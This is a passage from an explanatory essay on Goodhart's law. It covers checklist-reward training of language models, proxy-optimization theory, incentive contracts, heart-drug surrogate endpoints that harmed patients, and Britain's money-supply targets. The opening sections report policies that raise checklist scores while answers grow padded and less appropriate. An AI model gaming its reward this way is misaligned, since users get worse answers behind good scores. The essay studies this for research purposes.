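| Two general items added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on "avoid this" items | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| New items added during training | 10.6% | 38.7% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference of the grader | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |
| Coverage and precision combined | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested reweighting items, adding negative ones and updating the list during training. Such changes barely helped here. The two general items required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. On a long list, a policy can fail both and still score well, and a long answer that fails them gains nothing by removing one unnecessary sentence out of twenty. The precision score rises with each such removal. Well-chosen new items may do more, as *Chasing the Tail* found when it refined its checklists by comparing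 excellent answers.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' wording, which favours short, accurate answers, and their own reward favours them too. With different instructions, a variant of their method that had won 20.7% of comparisons won 88.6%. The combined reward still did well, at 84.8%, but fell behind that variant. In science, where the standard checklist had done less harm, a version with slightly more weight on coverage raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

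Gaps in the checklist also weaken this repair. A sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet an item, so a warning that the checklist's writers forgot to include would count as padding.

### Why omitted qualities get worse

When resources are limited, a policy that improves what the checklist measures is unlikely to leave everything else unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why, using a model in which the goal depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. The proxy depends on only some. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and resource limits prevent all of them from being high at once.

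Their first theorem states that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the optimization would not yet have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no attribute can fall below zero.

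| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for the goal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The website measures revenue and engagement perfectly throughout, but the goal still ends up lower than it started. At first the optimizer uses spare resources and harms nothing. Later, each gain in the proxy is outweighed by the loss of diversity and well-being it causes.

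The possible harm depends on the available trade-offs. If giving up one unit of well-being always added one unit of revenue, and both counted equally toward the goal, the exchange would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where extreme exchanges are always bad, so that the goal can stay above a given level only while every attribute stays within bounds. In those cases, optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes the goal below whatever level you choose, provided an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

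They suggest periodically updating the proxy as the omitted attributes change. The checklist method that added new items during training is similar, but its 10.6% win rate suggests that updates help little if they keep missing the quality that is declining. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, that quality was mainly conciseness, which fell by 2.9 points on the seven-point scale. Longer answers use up resources, including the reader's limited time.

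### Noise and distortion in bonus schemes

Economists faced the same problem when they asked how employers should reward work they can only partly measure. In 2002, George Baker distinguished two faults in a performance measure. *Noise* is variation the worker can't control. *Distortion* is a mismatch between the work that raises the measure and the work that advances the employer's goal.

In a simple version of Baker's model, a list f gives the value of an hour of each task to the employer, and a list g gives the effect of an hour of each task on the measure. If we draw f and g as arrows, distortion is the angle θ between them. With the best possible bonus, the employer gets this share of the gain that a perfect measure would bring:

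cos²θ · |g|² / (|g|² + N)

Here |g| is the length of the arrow g, and N is the noise variance times the worker's risk aversion. Removing all the noise brings the fraction to 1 but leaves cos²θ unchanged. If two tasks matter equally and the measure reflects only one, θ is 45 degrees and the employer can get at most half of the possible gain.

In this version, a bonus for one task doesn't change effort on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider tasks that compete for a worker's time. One of their examples is a teacher whose school wants pupils to learn both basic skills and higher-order thinking, but whose pupils are tested only on basic skills because no test measures higher-order thinking.

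Suppose that on a fixed wage the teacher willingly spends 20 hours a week on each. Let x be the change in hours spent on basic skills and y the change in hours spent on thinking. The teacher's personal cost of departing from the preferred week is

½x² + ½y² + ½xy

The last term means that extra hours on one task make hours on the other more tiring. An hour on basic skills raises the test score by one point, and the school pays a bonus of α per point. The teacher's best response is x = 4α/3 and y = −2α/3, so for every two hours the bonus adds to basic skills, it takes one away from thinking.

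A noisy test makes the bonus partly a lottery, and a teacher who dislikes risk has to be compensated for it. This costs the school ½Nα², with N defined as before. If an hour on either task is worth 12 to the school, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

α = (12 − ½ · 12) / (1 + ¾N) = 6 / (1 + ¾N)

A more precise test lowers N and so justifies a larger bonus. The last two columns of the table show the total gain over a fixed wage, after subtracting the teacher's cost and the cost of risk. In the last column, the school sets the same bonus but underestimates the value of teaching thinking, which is really 24 an hour.

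| Noise (N) | Bonus per point | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking | Gain if thinking is worth 12 an hour | Gain if it is worth 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 22 | 19 | 6 | −6 |
| 1⅓ | 3 | 24 | 18 | 12 | −12 |
| 0 | 6 | 28 | 16 | 24 | −24 |

If the school knows what thinking, the unmeasured task, is worth, a better test can't hurt it, because it could always keep the old bonus. Pupils get less practice in thinking, but the gain in basic skills is worth more. If the school has underestimated the value of thinking by half, the same improvement in the test quadruples the loss. With the correct value of 24, the best bonus is zero however noisy the test is, so a more precise test doesn't help the school set pay.

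Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured work is essential and the worker can shift effort freely between tasks, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The date is easy to check, but a builder who hurries may neglect details that the owner can't easily specify.

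Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula treats an unmeasured task as one with infinite noise. In that sense an omission is an extreme lack of precision, but fixing it requires measuring the neglected task. The school went wrong by measuring more precisely the task it already measured. Where the neglected task can't be measured, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job. One teacher could earn a bonus for basic skills while another teaches thinking for a fixed wage.

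An AI developer doesn't have to compensate a policy for risk, so noise has a different effect in training. But a developer who trusts a verifier more may train against it for longer, which has much the same effect as a larger bonus.

### Is omission a kind of extremal Goodhart?

Garrabrant does not list omission as a separate variety, and the same omission can do harm in more than one way. Suppose a company hires applicants by their scores on a mathematics test and ignores writing ability. If the two skills are unrelated among applicants, the people it hires will write about as well as the average applicant. The omitted skill then acts like random error in the score, so the failure is regressional.

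The website example is closer to causal Goodhart, though it resembles the extremal kind. The proxy and the goal rise together while resources are spare and diverge once the resource limit is reached, much as in Garrabrant's example of a circular boundary. But the goal is the same sum of four attributes at every stage, and the measurements never become less accurate. Instead, the optimizer changes how it raises the proxy. Ordinarily, a site with better engagement may also have a healthier community because good management produces both, but taking resources from one to improve the other breaks that link.

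Two results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also suggest a causal failure in medical checklists. One resembles Garrabrant's test of finding high scorers instead of producing them. The researchers trained one model only to imitate a published set of example answers, with no checklist reward. It scored 35.1 on coverage, above the weighted sum's 31.9 in the same comparison, and 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model's 54.1. High coverage and good answers can therefore go together when a model learns to write like a better author. The test is imperfect because the example answers may have been good for reasons unrelated to coverage.

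Much of the damage also came early. In a repeat of the medical training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps and ended at 23.8. More than half of the loss came in those first 50 steps, whereas stopping early should have avoided most of it if the failure occurred only in extreme cases. With the rewritten groups, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by the end.

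## Heart drugs that improved the test result and not the patient

Doctors prescribe heart drugs to keep patients alive, but deaths are rare and take years to count, so drug developers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory or monitor reading that serves as a proxy for survival or for events such as heart attacks. A surrogate can predict deaths well among untreated patients and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose drugs, because a drug may change the reading without changing the outcome. The evidence for this kind of causal failure in medical checklists was indirect, but researchers can test for it directly in drugs by giving a treatment to randomly chosen patients and counting the deaths.

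### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

In the 1980s, 8 to 15 percent of Americans who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. About half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed the cause was an *arrhythmia*, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Many survivors also had *ventricular premature beats*, early extra beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats often cause no symptoms, but a portable recorder can count them over 24 hours.

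*Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* reports that patients with 10 or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as patients with fewer, and that drugs could control about 90% of such arrhythmias. Patients with frequent extra beats also tended to have weak hearts, so heart damage might have caused both the beats and the deaths. But the beats still predicted death after the researchers allowed for other risk factors, which made it more plausible that suppressing them would save lives.

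Earlier trials had not settled the question. Beta-blockers reduced deaths, but they act on the heart in many other ways. Most trials of other rhythm drugs were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of 500 patients. It showed that doctors could recruit patients and adjust their doses, but it was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

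The full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first took a drug openly while doctors adjusted the dose and checked the recordings. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). One of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which. This design favored the surrogate, because every patient randomized had already responded to one of the drugs.

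The trial's safety board reviewed the results on April 11, 1989, and the deaths came as a surprise, as the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, over an average of ten months. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch also reports, was 63 deaths against 26:

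| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs increased the kind of death that doctors hoped they would prevent. Fainting, angina, new heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who tracked those as well as the extra beats would still have missed the danger.

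Researchers continued the trial with moricizine and tried to enroll patients who had more to gain. The new patients had weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, and doctors could use a higher dose (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). The researchers stopped this second trial early too, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on moricizine and a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

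### Why the harm was hard to see without a trial

Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the results especially surprising because CAST's patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have missed the harm, because patients who respond well to a drug may have been healthier to begin with.

Researchers later compared two groups of patients from the two trials, 1,778 whose extra beats were easy to suppress and 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia. Fewer of them had a history of heart failure or an earlier heart attack, and their hearts pumped better on average. After adjusting for such factors, the researchers still found a 34% difference. A doctor who compared patients whose beats disappeared on a drug with patients whose beats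 persisted could therefore wrongly conclude that suppression saves lives. CAST avoided this mistake because its placebo group also consisted of patients whose beats the drugs could suppress.

This way of selecting patients may also have weakened the surrogate. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, found no relation between the number of extra beats and death in CAST's placebo group, but in the drug group, patients who started with more extra beats died more often. With only 26 events in the placebo group, though, the study could easily have missed a real relation there.

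### What a perfect recorder would have changed

A small model with invented numbers can separate the quality of the recorder from the effect of the drug. Heart damage is the hidden cause:

damage → extra beats → reading

damage → risk of death

drug → extra beats

In this model, extra heartbeats do not affect the risk of death. Suppose heart damage has a standard deviation of 1 across patients, and that extra beats and risk each equal the damage plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The recorder adds further noise when it measures the extra beats. A drug lowers every patient's extra beats by 2 units without repairing any damage.

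| Recorder noise (standard deviation) | Correlation between reading and risk | Average risk in the tenth of patients with the highest readings | Fall in risk expected from the correlation | Actual fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 0 |

The expected fall is the difference in average risk between two groups of untreated patients whose readings differ by 2. It describes those patients correctly but is wrong about what the drug will do. If a side effect of the drug adds 0.3 to everyone's risk, the actual fall becomes −0.3 in every row.

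A better recorder helps identify the patients most at risk, but it makes the forecast of the drug's benefit less accurate. Noise pulls the forecast toward zero, as in the recruiter's regression formula, and here zero is the correct forecast. Someone with a perfect recorder would trust the surrogate more and expect almost twice as much benefit from the drug.

Measuring the hidden cause more precisely can reduce this error. Suppose an analyst has a perfect recorder, also measures damage, and compares only patients with similar measured damage. If the damage measurement has noise of 0.5, the expected reduction in risk shrinks from 1.60 to 0.89. With noise of 0.1, it shrinks to 0.08. Imperfect measures of damage may explain why extra beats still predicted death in the earlier studies after researchers had adjusted for weak hearts. But the analyst has to know which hidden cause to measure, and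 this method can't reveal a harmful side effect.

CAST tested particular drugs, so it doesn't show whether suppressing extra beats is useless in itself. All three drugs block sodium channels, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* notes, and heart cells use these channels to pass on electrical signals. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to the drugs' use in scarred hearts with a poor blood supply. Suppression might have helped slightly while the drugs did more harm by another route, though this wouldn't change a doctor's decision about whether to prescribe them.

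### Raising "good" cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Several companies therefore developed drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL). Blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol, and most of these drugs also lower LDL cholesterol, which doctors consider harmful.

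Torcetrapib was the first of these drugs to reach a large trial. All 15,067 patients took a statin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and a randomly chosen group also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in that group had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%, both desired changes. But Pfizer halted the trial when 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on the statin alone, MDedge reported. In the published analysis, torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% and of major cardiovascular events by 25%.

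Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, but that does not seem to explain the deaths. Patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose blood pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The investigators also considered a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that affects the body's salt balance, and harm from blocking CETP itself, but could not establish the cause.

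Torcetrapib may have been a bad drug, so it alone doesn't show that HDL cholesterol is a bad target. Dalcetrapib is a better test because it raised HDL cholesterol by about 30% with almost no effect on LDL, and patients tolerated it well. It did not reduce major cardiovascular events (*Lipoprotein(a) in Cardiovascular Diseases and Emerging Therapeutic Strategies*).

*Mendelian randomization* tests whether a reading affects disease without using a drug. Researchers compare people who inherited different variants of a gene that affects the reading. Chance decides which variant a parent passes on, so the groups should be alike in diet, income and habits, and a later illness can't change the variant. Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied one such variant in 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not. They also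 tested a score that combined 14 common variants. Inheriting higher HDL cholesterol did not reduce the risk of a heart attack, as HealthDay reported.

A drug may even raise HDL cholesterol by interfering with the removal of cholesterol from the body. HDL helps carry cholesterol from the tissues to the liver, which removes it. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* suggests that blocking CETP blocks part of this route, so cholesterol builds up in HDL instead of leaving the blood. If so, a perfectly accurate HDL test would show the build-up, and doctors would mistake it for progress.

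### A reading that passed the test

LDL cholesterol has been a much more reliable guide to whether a drug helps patients. *Efficacy and safety of obicetrapib in patients with dyslipidemia* gives a rule of thumb that each 40 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) reduction in LDL goes with about 22% less cardiovascular risk. Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London, gives nearly the same figure in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. Ray's main argument is that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. If only one kind of drug had worked, some other effect of that drug might have been responsible, but five kinds are unlikely to share the same helpful side effect.

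Genetic evidence supports this. According to *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy*, people whose genes give them less CETP have fewer cardiovascular events, in line with their lower LDL cholesterol. The same review attributes the modest benefit of anacetrapib, another CETP drug, to lower levels of non-HDL cholesterol. Evacetrapib fits this explanation less well, because it had strong effects on both HDL and LDL cholesterol and was safe, but did not reduce cardiovascular events during its trial.

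A drug can also lower LDL cholesterol and still harm patients. By Ray's figure, torcetrapib's 25% reduction should prevent about 12% of cardiovascular events in patients who start at 80 mg/dL. In the trial, the drug raised the rate of those events by 25%. Trials of other drugs can show that lowering LDL helps, but they can't rule out that a new drug does harm in some other way.

Regulators still accept some of this risk. Enlicitide is the first pill that blocks PCSK9, a protein that interferes with the removal of LDL cholesterol from the blood. It lowered LDL by 56% and 59% in two trials and won approval in July 2026, before anyone knew its effect on heart attacks or deaths. Injected antibodies that act on the same protein have already reduced cardiovascular events, so the LDL results are not the only evidence for enlicitide.

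CETP drugs are also being developed again, now mainly to lower LDL. *Lipid management in type 2 diabetes and non-HDL-cholesterol* reports that one of them, obicetrapib, lowered LDL cholesterol by 33% compared with a placebo in a trial of 2,530 high-risk patients. The European Commission approved it in September 2026 but requires the company to submit the final results of PREVAIL, a trial that counts cardiovascular events, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). Barchart reported that the company expects results from an interim analysis in early 2027. PREVAIL will test whether choosing a better surrogate was enough to produce a CETP drug that reduces cardiovascular events, after most of the class failed.

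### When genes and a trial disagree

Genetic evidence can also support a target that then fails in a trial. Genetic studies have long pointed to lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, as a cause of heart disease. The first large trial of a drug aimed at it, reported in November 2026, tested pelacarsen in 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease. The drug lowered Lp(a) by 78% but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes, urgent artery procedures or cardiovascular deaths, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026).

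NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) lists possible explanations for pelacarsen's failure. Lp(a) may only be a marker of some other cause of heart disease. Treatment may have started too late or been too short, or the drug may help only people with higher Lp(a) or poorly controlled blood pressure and cholesterol. The problem may also be specific to pelacarsen, and other companies are still testing different Lp(a) drugs.

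Ray still thinks that Lp(a) causes heart disease, but is less sure that lowering it will prevent events in patients like these. These beliefs are compatible because people who inherit low Lp(a) have it from birth, whereas the patients in the trial started treatment after decades of damage. A genetic study can therefore correctly identify a cause but poorly predict the effect of five years of treatment late in life.

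### Is a randomized trial just a better measurement?

Arguably, medicine did solve these problems by measuring better, since a randomized trial is a kind of measurement. The trial also has to be precise enough to detect harm. If the pilot study before CAST had split its 500 patients evenly among its four drugs and the placebo, then at CAST's death rates about 3 patients would have died on the placebo and 8 on a drug as harmful as encainide or flecainide. That difference could easily be due to chance. CAST compared two groups, each about seven times as large.

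The recorder measures M, the number of extra beats, while the trial measures how much G, survival, changes when doctors give a drug that changes M. No number of recordings from untreated patients could have shown that effect. To learn it, researchers have to wait for the deaths that the surrogate was supposed to let them avoid counting, and the treatment may kill some of the patients.

A trial's results also apply most reliably to patients like those who took part. Two recent reviews argue that doctors have applied CAST's results too broadly. After the trial, medical guidelines warned against flecainide for people with many other kinds of structural heart disease, although CAST had studied only patients who had survived a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular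 Arrhythmias* adds that only 19% of CAST's patients had had angioplasty to open blocked arteries and another 19% had had bypass surgery, and that many therefore still had a poor blood supply to the heart. The drug may well be safer for some patients today, but neither CAST nor good recordings of their heartbeats can show which ones.

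## Britain's money-supply targets

From 1976 to 1987, in the case that gave Goodhart's law its name, Britain set targets for the growth of its broad money supply, mainly to bring down inflation. Inflation fell, but the money supply often overshot its targets and became a poor guide to spending and prices. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy, thought statistical relationships like these collapse because attempts at control change how people behave. Other economists think the official statistics added up money in the wrong way. Economists had no trial like CAST to test these explanations, because no government can assign monetary policies to countries at random.

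### Why Britain watched sterling M3

The main target was *sterling M3* (£M3), a measure of *broad money*. It consisted of the public's notes and coins plus UK residents' sterling deposits in UK banks. It therefore included both current accounts, which people use to pay bills, and large deposits that companies held to earn interest.

People who spend more tend to hold more money. Economists express the link as

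M · V = P · Y

where M is the stock of money, P is the price level and Y is the country's output, so that P · Y is total spending on that output. V is *velocity*, the number of times a year that the average pound pays for part of it. If velocity stays the same while money grows by 8% and output by 2%, prices must rise by about 6%. The equation is always true, because V is simply spending divided by money, but it helps a government only if velocity is predictable. Britain adopted its targets partly on the assumption that it was, according to the Bank of England's *Divisia measures of money* (1993).

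Economists disagree about how good the evidence for £M3 was. In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country, including Britain, tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable past relation to national income. However, Hotson, who joined the Bank of England as a junior economist in 1978, reports in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that the Bank's researchers had found reasonably stable equations for M1, which covers only cash and current accounts, but none for M3.

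£M3 had another attraction, which was an accounting link to the government's own finances:

growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government bonds sold outside the banks + bank lending in sterling + net flows from abroad

A target for £M3 therefore put pressure on ministers to borrow less. When the Bank proposed a second target, for M1, in 1977, a Treasury official objected that this second target would give the Bank much more say over interest rates. If Hotson is right, Britain chose its proxy more for political convenience than for accuracy, and the relation that later collapsed had never been firm.

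### Eleven years of targets

Denis Healey, the Labour chancellor, announced a 12% target for M3 growth in July 1976, largely to calm the markets during a run on the pound. A range of 9–13% for £M3 followed in December. After an overshoot, Healey's officials had no rule for how far to raise interest rates, and they could explain the overshoot away if the markets believed them.

Margaret Thatcher's government made the targets stricter. In March 1980 its *Medium-Term Financial Strategy* set ranges for money-supply growth that fell each year, from 7–11% in 1980–81 to 4–8% in 1983–84, and ruled out any departure from the money supply policy. The table shows some of the results, including figures that ministers gave Parliament, as published in its official record (Hansard 1985; Hansard 1987).

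| Financial year | Target range for £M3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | Far above the range |
| 1984–85 | 6–10% | Just under 10% |
| 1985–86 | 5–9% | Above the range when the government suspended the target in October 1985 |
| 1986–87 | 11–15% | 19% |

The first year fit the theory least well. While £M3 was growing much too fast, inflation fell from 22% in May 1980 to 13% in January 1981, and the country was in a severe recession. The government cut interest rates twice that year despite the overshoot. Hotson reports that Gordon Richardson, the Bank's governor, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer. If it reads warm when you can see frost on the ground, you conclude that it is broken.

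In CAST, the drugs improved the proxy and harmed the patients. In Britain, inflation came down although the proxy barely responded to treatment.

The government gradually loosened the system. In the 1981 Budget, the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, attributed the overshoot partly to "special factors" but admitted there might have been other causes (Hansard, 1981). A year later, he raised the range for 1982–83 from the 5–9% planned in 1980 to 8–12%, and applied it to M1 and a measure broader than £M3, as well as to £M3 itself (Hansard, 1982). The 1987 Budget set no target for broad money (Hansard, 1987).

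### Goodhart's explanation

Goodhart's 1975 paper came a year before Britain published its first money-supply target. It covered Britain's experience after adopting a new approach to controlling money and credit in 1971. In the paper's reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls that experience troublesome and at times unhappy. In a later account, Goodhart adds that by 1975 the relation between money and income had broken down in many countries, most severely for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its target.

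Goodhart's law can't have rested on much experience with published targets. Hotson dates the first of them to late 1974, in West Germany, and says the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975. Healey said, however, that Britain had worked to secret targets since 1973. Goodhart describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Britain's published targets are therefore better seen as a test of the law than as its source.

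The test went largely as Goodhart would have expected, because banks and their customers kept changing what they did. In the 1970s, the Bank of England sometimes limited the growth of banks' balance sheets, and some business moved into close substitutes outside the controls. In October 1979, the government abolished its restrictions on moving money abroad, which made the limits useless because banks and borrowers could avoid them by doing business offshore. Business that had left the banks returned in the early 1980s, which disrupted the Bank's equations for broad money. Banks also expanded into mortgages, which building societies had mostly provided. When a family borrowed from a bank instead of a building society, £M3 grew even though the family paid no more for its house.

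The government changed its behaviour too, by *overfunding*, which means selling more bonds than it needed to cover its borrowing. Suppose £M3 is £100 billion, the government borrows £10 billion and sells £10 billion of bonds outside the banks, and banks lend £12 billion. If no money flows in from abroad, £M3 grows by 12%. If the government sells £13 billion of bonds instead, the buyers pay for the extra bonds out of their deposits, and £M3 grows by only 9%. The buyers are no poorer, since they hold bonds in place of deposits, and they may spend almost as much as before. Some people at the time alleged that overfunding also let companies profit by borrowing through short-term bills and depositing the money, which would push £M3 back up.

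The economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. An equation estimated from past data describes how people behaved under the policies of the time. In symbols,

y = F(x, θ(λ))

where y is an outcome such as spending, x is a set of conditions such as the money supply, λ is the government's policy rule, and θ stands for the equation's coefficients. If people take the policy rule into account when they make decisions, then a new rule changes θ, and the old coefficients can't predict its effects. Coefficients that don't depend on the policy rule are safe to use.

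Goodhart thinks the law contains the core of Lucas's argument but is more general, because it also covers authorities that adjust their own behaviour, for example by overfunding, so they can say they met a target. However, Lucas derived his critique from a theory of how people make decisions, which Goodhart's remark lacked.

### Giving each kind of money its own weight

The Conservative politician Ian Gilmour joked that monetary policy had become "the uncontrollable in pursuit of the indefinable". Goodhart's law is about control, but money was also hard to define. In 1970 the Bank of England's *The importance of money* had already found that no clear line separates money from other assets.

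£M3 counts a pound in a savings deposit the same as a pound in cash, although people rarely use savings deposits to make payments. In 1980 William Barnett, then at the US Federal Reserve Board, proposed weighting each kind of money by how useful it is for making payments, using an index that François Divisia had devised in 1925.

Nobody can observe this usefulness directly, so the index infers it from the interest that people give up. Let R be the return on a *benchmark*, a safe asset that can't be used for payments, and let r be the return on a given kind of money. The *user cost* of that money is R − r. Somebody who keeps £100 in an account that pays nothing, when the benchmark pays 10%, gives up £10 a year and presumably gets something for it. Multiplying each user cost by the amount of that money gives the total that people pay for it, and each kind's share s of the combined total determines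 its weight. The index D then grows as follows:

ln D(now) − ln D(before) = Σ s̄ · (ln m(now) − ln m(before))

where m is the amount of each kind of money and s̄ is the average of its share at the two dates.

Suppose there are only two kinds of money. Current accounts pay no interest, savings deposits pay 9% and the benchmark pays 10%, so the user costs are 10% and 1%. During the year, people move some money out of current accounts, and savings deposits grow strongly:

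| | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current accounts (£ billion) | 50 | 45 | −10% |
| Savings deposits (£ billion) | 150 | 180 | +20% |
| Simple total (£ billion) | 200 | 225 | +12.5% |
| Divisia index | 100 | 96.9 | −3.1% |

Current accounts make up a quarter of the total at the start but have 77% of the weight in the Divisia index. A government with a target of 7–11% would conclude from the total that money was too loose and raise interest rates, but would conclude from the Divisia index that money was already very tight.

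Mills (1983), in *Composite monetary indicators for the United Kingdom*, calculated a Divisia version of £M3. Its growth fell continuously from the end of 1978 to the second quarter of 1980, while the growth of £M3 itself dipped briefly and recovered. Mills attributes this to a sharp rise in interest rates, which made money for everyday payments grow more slowly than other deposits and gave it more weight in the Divisia measure. The government had raised its main interest rate to a record 17% in November 1979, partly to slow the growth of £M3. The higher rate encouraged people to hold the kinds of money that £M3 overcounted, so trying to control this proxy increased its error.

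### What a better index explains

The strongest published support for Barnett's view is Belongia's *Measurement Matters* (1996). Belongia repeated five recent studies that had challenged conventional views about how money affects the economy, changing only the measure of money, from a simple total to a Divisia index of the same assets. The change reversed the main conclusion of four studies and gave mixed results for the fifth. A reported breakdown in the relation between money and the economy may therefore reflect only a fault in the simple total. But five studies are a small sample, and Belongia picked studies with surprising results, which are the most likely to depend on a flawed measure.

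The British evidence is weaker. In data from 1963 to 1980, Mills found that an extra pound of M1 was associated with £1.46 of extra national income, and an extra pound of the other deposits in £M3 with only £0.67, so weighting them equally in a simple total was a mistake. The broad Divisia indexes were also more closely related to income than the simple totals. But £M3 did better for prices, and there was little sign that changes in Divisia money led to changes in prices. The government wanted to reduce inflation, so this result counts against Divisia as a replacement target. Mills also found that none of the simple totals added much to a forecast of current income that already used past income.

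The Bank of England compared a Divisia index with M4, a measure that includes building society deposits, for the years 1977 to 1992. The velocity of Divisia money was steadier. Both measures helped predict inflation and spending over the medium term, and the Bank judged Divisia perhaps slightly more reliable. The Bank's equations worked well for households but badly for companies.

Better weights would not have removed the whole overshoot. In the third quarter of 1981, M4 was 16.7% higher than a year before, and the Divisia index, which uses such weights, was 12.5% higher. The target range for £M3 was 6–10%. The comparison is rough because nobody had set a range for M4 or the Divisia index, but growth in the Divisia index would also have looked too high while policy was bringing inflation down.

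### Which variety of Goodhart's law was it?

On Barnett's account, the failure is closest to model insufficiency, the kind of extremal Goodhart that a better model can fix. A simple total was a tolerable approximation while the different kinds of money grew at similar rates, but a bad one once record interest rates made their growth rates diverge. Goodhart's account implies a causal failure, because the government's intervention changed the link between money and spending. It also has an adversarial side, since banks looked for ways around the controls. A better index would help less with these two problems than with the one Barnett describes.

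Two other measures of money help to show how much of the damage came from targeting. M1 had barely been targeted when its equations broke down. It had no published target range until March 1982, and that same year a Bank economist found that the equations had become "useless for policy". The main reason was that banks had begun to pay interest on current accounts. M0, which consists mostly of notes and coins, became a target in 1984, but nine years later the Bank still considered it probably the best short-term indicator of inflation.

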